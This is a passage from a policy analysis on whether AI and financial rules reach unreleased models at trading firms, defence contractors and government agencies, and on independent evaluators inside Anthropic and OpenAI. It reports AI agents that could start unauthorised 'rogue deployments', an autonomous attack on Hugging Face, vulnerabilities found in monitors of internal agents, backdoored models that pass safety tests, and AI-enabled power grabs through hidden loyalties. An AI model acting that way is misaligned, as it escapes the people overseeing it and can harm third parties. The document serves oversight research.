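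The price predictor probably does not count as a general-purpose model, which must be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest checking whether a model used more than 10^23 FLOP in training and can generate language, or images or video from text. The predictor used more training compute than that but generates none of these. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not trading.

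### Defence contractors and government agencies

The two state laws would generally apply to a defence contractor that trained the same language model. But SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a classified contract might excuse the contractor from publishing a framework. Both laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

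Government agencies are even less likely to be covered. New York's definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental bodies, and states generally can't regulate federal agencies in any case. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company makes them. A company loses this exclusion if it also uses or sells the system for civilian work.

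In October, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a Senate bill on disclosure by the Pentagon's AI suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions, would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and any cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted.

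The companies would have to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a serious flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days of learning that it was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Several leading developers would probably qualify, since the department's 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each.

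The bill would add little to public knowledge, because the reports would go to the Pentagon. It would also apply only to companies with large AI contracts, so a trading firm would have nothing to report, and neither would a contractor that trained a model with its own money and had no such contract. If an agency trained a model itself, there would be no supplier to question.

### What financial supervisors may ask

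None of the AI laws considered so far covers the price predictor, but financial supervisors can still ask about it. Under the EU's main law on financial markets, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national supervisor, which can then demand a description of the firm's trading strategies, limits and safety controls. The Dutch authorities could question the imagined firm about the predictor, and about the language model if it helped choose trades.

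In the United States, the SEC can inspect the records of investment advisers and brokers registered with it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and similar contracts, tried to go further in 2015 by proposing that certain algorithmic traders keep their source code ready for inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that this would endanger their most valuable secrets, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020.

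A 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee examined how much the supervisors understood about AI in trading. The staff obtained information from six hedge funds, including Citadel, Renaissance Technologies and Bridgewater. The funds used different terms for their systems, such as "optimizers" and "expert systems". All the systems met a definition of AI that Congress had adopted, but several funds told the staff that they did not consider theirs to be AI. A supervisor that asked a firm whether it used AI could therefore get an honest but misleading answer.

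Regulators told the staff that existing rules applied to AI, but the staff found that nobody had explained how. Biden's 2023 order only encouraged independent agencies such as the SEC and the CFTC to act. The report recommended common definitions, regular audits and a requirement that funds classify their AI systems by risk and report the results. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew its proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which the report had cited as one of the few recent steps.

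These supervisors are the officials most likely to be in regular contact with a trading firm, and their job is to protect investors and keep markets stable. They might ask whether a model could flood an exchange with mistaken orders, but they have no particular reason to ask whether it could find weaknesses in a power company's software. New York has partly connected financial supervision with AI safety by having its financial regulator administer the RAISE Act, although the SEC is the main supervisor of most large trading firms.

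### Which rules cover which organisations

The trading firm and the contractor in the table are each assumed to have more than $500 million in revenue and enough presence in the relevant jurisdiction. The contractor's model is a general-purpose model for military use only.

| Rules | Trading firm, language model | Trading firm, price predictor | Defence contractor | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
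| California's SB 53 (in force) | Yes | No | Yes, unless a federal contract conflicts | No, if federal |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Disputable | No | No | No, for military and security uses |
| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | No known duty |
| US export controls | If the model or access to it goes abroad and the government acts | Same | Same | Unlikely |
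| Senate bill on military suppliers (proposed) | No | No | Yes, with $100 million or more in AI deals | No |
| Financial supervisors (in force) | If used in trading | Yes | No | No |

### Compute, revenue, release or capability

Compute suits a rule about secret models because a developer can calculate it before training begins and a regulator could estimate it without seeing the model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law applies to them, which they easily can with a compute threshold.

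A fixed compute threshold exempts more capable models every year, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If algorithms for language models improved 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, the imagined firm could wait 15 months and then train an equally good language model with less than 10^26 FLOP, and neither state law would cover it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro already needed only about 10^25 FLOP for its main training stage. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but the laws would then also cover many weaker models and their developers.

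California added its revenue test to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and its supporters raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The higher revenue threshold makes little difference to rich trading firms, because a firm that can pay $625 million for one training run out of its own income will almost always have revenue above $500 million.

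The revenue test exempts companies with a lot of capital and few sales from the rules for "large" developers. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it reaches its goal, could train a frontier model without becoming one. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but in California it would face no civil penalty for failing to. New York's original act avoided this problem by using training cost instead of revenue. MultiState reports that the act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute.

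Release is the easiest legal trigger for outsiders to check, and it is when most people first encounter a model. A rule that applies only from release also leaves companies free to experiment in private. But it exempts any organisation that never releases its models, and gives others a reason to keep theirs internal. A developer that releases a model in California has to publish a report on it, and since June it has also risked a delay at the federal government's request.

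The June 2026 order uses capability instead, which is closer to what worries the government. A small model that is excellent at hacking would qualify, but a huge model that only predicts prices would not. However, officials can't test a model they don't know about. The test is also classified, so a developer may not be able to tell whether its own model qualifies.

A government could combine these approaches by requiring a short, confidential notice of every training run above a certain size and testing only the models that turn out to be general. Firms that train large price predictors would also have to file a notice, and someone would need to keep the threshold up to date. California's legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are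 due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that the law applies.

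## What unreported capability means for safety

An organisation that never releases its model can usually keep most of the model's capabilities confidential. This secrecy may do no harm, but it prevents the scrutiny that follows a release and can delay warnings that other people need.

### Warnings that come too late

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. If the developer reports this, the software's makers can look for the flaws and fix them before anyone else has such a model. Otherwise, the makers may first learn of the danger from an attack.

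Defenders have limited time to make repairs because dangerous abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to reach these abilities first and many others to follow as training gets cheaper. If a developer holds a model for six months before release, and open-weight models are three months behind public ones, a warning at the start of the six months gives defenders nine months before anyone can download a similar model, compared with three months if the warning comes on the day of release.

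A secret model delays defenders only if it is ahead of public models in some respect. A trading firm six months behind the leading developers would rarely have anything new to warn defenders about, so this harm is more likely to come from those developers' internal models.

Governments that judge the state of AI by public models will also prepare for less capable AI than already exists. Delaney and Acharya describe policymakers as "flying blind" about what companies have internally. Even a company's public account can leave out something important. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure was plausibly higher.

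The public learned of the difference because METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had read the private version. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The numbers hardly differ, but a government with only the public version would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was.

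### Faults and accidents that nobody else studies

Users and independent researchers can't look for faults in a secret model. Its owner's staff tend to test for problems they already expect, so they may miss others.

Outside testers have found vulnerabilities even at companies with large safety teams. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI. A trading firm or ministry that tested its model without outside help would probably miss some faults too.

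A faulty model can do damage without a public release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security measures. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

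Faults can also pass from one model to the next, because developers use internal models to help train new ones. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers made models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. A secretive organisation that built on another developer's open-weight model could inherit such a fault, and would have no outside users to discover it.

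Developers can learn from each other's accidents only if they hear about them. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Every developer could use that lesson. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, since the victim was another company, but an accident that damaged only the developer's own systems would be much easier to hide.

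Trading firms have also had to learn from one another's accidents. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a market maker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers. The SEC investigated and published an account of the mistake, so other firms could check their own procedures.

### A small group with an advantage nobody can contest

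The most serious harm would come from a capability that gave its owner power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could make it easier to seize power. People attempting this have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check.

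The head of a government or company might replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Somebody might build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that an army then adopts. Or a small group might have sole use of models far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

Secrecy makes all this easier. Courts, legislators and rivals can't oppose a plan they don't know about, and auditors can't look for hidden loyalties in a model that nobody has disclosed. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders could replace part of the check that reluctant soldiers provide. That makes it more worrying that the Pentagon has asked for a model that rarely refuses.

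The danger depends on how far ahead the group is. If several developers are only months apart, the others could soon match the leader. A lead of a few months might still be enough if AI progress became much faster, or if the group needed to use its advantage only once. A trading firm could use such a lead to make a great deal of money, but it has no troops or public authority. An army, an intelligence agency or a developer working closely with a government could more plausibly seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several institutions to have access to the strongest capabilities so that no single group controls them. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to seize power in this way.

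### Trading models that act alike

In finance, many separate models could cause trouble by behaving alike. If crowding leads many of them to sell at once, prices fall further, and firms that reach their loss limits have to sell even more.

Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, documented a similar problem with much simpler programs after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. They found that one investor's program had been selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts on a share index. Fast trading firms bought some of these contracts, then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, so trading volume was high even though there were very few real buyers.

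Supervisors have less evidence about modern AI. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks from AI. The Bank of England gave a similar warning in April 2025. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of those that firms named. These findings explain how AI could make firms act alike, but they don't show that it has.

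Secrecy may even help here, since firms with private models are less likely to crowd into the same trades. But a supervisor who can't compare the private models may not discover a shared weakness until a crisis.

### The case for secrecy

Publication can spread dangerous capabilities as well as warnings about them. A developer that explains how it gave a model a harmful ability helps others do the same. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer can't take back weights it has released. Even the news that something is possible can help a well-equipped rival, as happened with GPT-3. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses and withheld the details, which attackers could have used.

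A few large developers are also easier to oversee than many small ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing the largest users of compute, "at least for a time". Those developers could use their lead to build defences before weaker models become dangerous. This may work in cybersecurity, where a strong model can find flaws for defenders to fix, but Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a large advantage in biotechnology.

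A price predictor inside a trading firm may pose no danger to anyone outside the markets. It can't write malicious software or explain how to grow a pathogen, and no customer can misuse it. Its mistakes mostly cost the firm money, as Knight's did. If the firm had to publish the model, competitors would copy it and the public would gain little safety.

A private general model may have the same harmful abilities as a public one, but its users are a few thousand employees whom the firm knows and can monitor, while a public model may have hundreds of millions of users. Keeping the model private therefore reduces the risk of deliberate misuse, but it also hides faults and accidents.

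In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, rejects the idea that a few careful companies can keep AI safe. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects to private companies deciding who may do frontier research and which research is acceptable. One example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski argues that the company should never have assumed the decision was its own.

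Konwinski also argues that concentration makes AI less safe, because fewer people can look for mistakes: "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." Medicine and aviation improved because experts could openly challenge one another's assumptions. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons, where scientists from different institutions could work on frontier models and study their faults without joining a private company. But Konwinski doesn't want complete openness, so somebody would still have to decide what the commons should withhold.

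People who disagree about disclosure are often talking about different kinds of information. Defenders mainly need to know what a model can do and what has gone wrong with it, whereas attackers and competitors gain most from its weights and training methods. A developer could report abilities and accidents without releasing weights or methods. But the evidence for a safety claim often contains commercial secrets, so outsiders can't check the claim unless the developer lets somebody see them.

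### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced the first of these arrangements in October, with six people from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and a workspace.

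Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The independent evaluators see more of this material than the public does and report their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive information but can't veto their reports, as Boero also notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

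OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Further details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of its terms |
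|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no results published on internal-only models |
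| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Delays give OpenAI time to fix problems before attackers can read about them, which is one of the principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

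Transluce's terms matter most for secret models. Its staff will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish the results. The full findings, including any dangers, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees can point out problems that an assessor would not think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist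 yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Wider access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of the evidence they can't see.

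Cotra argues that opaque judgement is a poor basis for safety standards, because the field has no settled way to measure whether humans could lose control of AI. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Testing specific claims would show readers more clearly what an evaluator had checked, though they still couldn't see all the evidence.

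The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. An auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. In its report on the four companies, METR admitted that it had let the companies leave the project silently and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to its findings. The later arrangement at Anthropic is stronger because METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to be there.

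### Whether a trading firm would let evaluators in

A trading firm would have much less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to let in outside evaluators. Those two companies want customers and governments to trust their models, and both made commitments on outside evaluation under an agreement with the White House. A proprietary trading firm doesn't sell models and has made no such promise. An evaluator with an employee's access might also learn trading methods worth billions of dollars and later join a competitor.

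Evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, and that attackers had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A trading firm would still have to trust METR's security as well as its own.

A narrower arrangement could meet some of these objections. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and trading firms already make many departing employees wait before joining a rival. An evaluator could also test a firm's general model for skill in hacking or biology without seeing any trades or market data. That would reveal dangerous abilities, but the evaluator would need the firm's records to find out whether its AI agents had misbehaved in daily use.

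A firm would probably refuse such tests unless its lenders, insurers or clients insisted on them, or a regulator accepted them in place of an inspection.

### Inspectors and confidential reports

The law can require inspection of organisations that would never volunteer for it. Delaney and Acharya compare internal models to dangerous pathogens, which governments regulate even in laboratories that sell nothing. An American laboratory that works with anthrax must register with the government, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release. A government could impose similar duties on anyone who trains a general model above a certain size.

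Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some large banks. Bank supervisors have much more power than METR, because a bank can't expel them or withhold its records. They also keep most of what they learn confidential, which would suit a trading firm better than a public report.

Defence agencies could admit only inspectors with security clearances. A useful precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to check safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Its inspectors hold clearances, and some work permanently at the sites. The board can't order changes, but it publishes its unclassified recommendations and the energy secretary has to respond to them. A similar body for military AI would need people who are good at testing models, and would have to compete with the leading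 developers to hire them. The Pentagon might also resist, since its AI office has recently cut back what it publishes.

Confidential reports would be cheaper than sending inspectors. An organisation could tell the government what its model can do, how it uses the model and what accidents have happened, without revealing its methods to competitors. Officials could then warn the makers of vulnerable software without naming the source. But what a report says about a model's abilities depends on the tests the organisation has run. If it has never tested the model for hacking ability, it can honestly report that it knows of none.

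Reporting only to the government also means that few people know what the reports contain. An intelligence agency that learned of a weakness in widely used software might keep it secret and use it to spy on other countries. Letting legislators with security clearances read the reports would make such decisions easier to challenge, but would also make a leak more likely.
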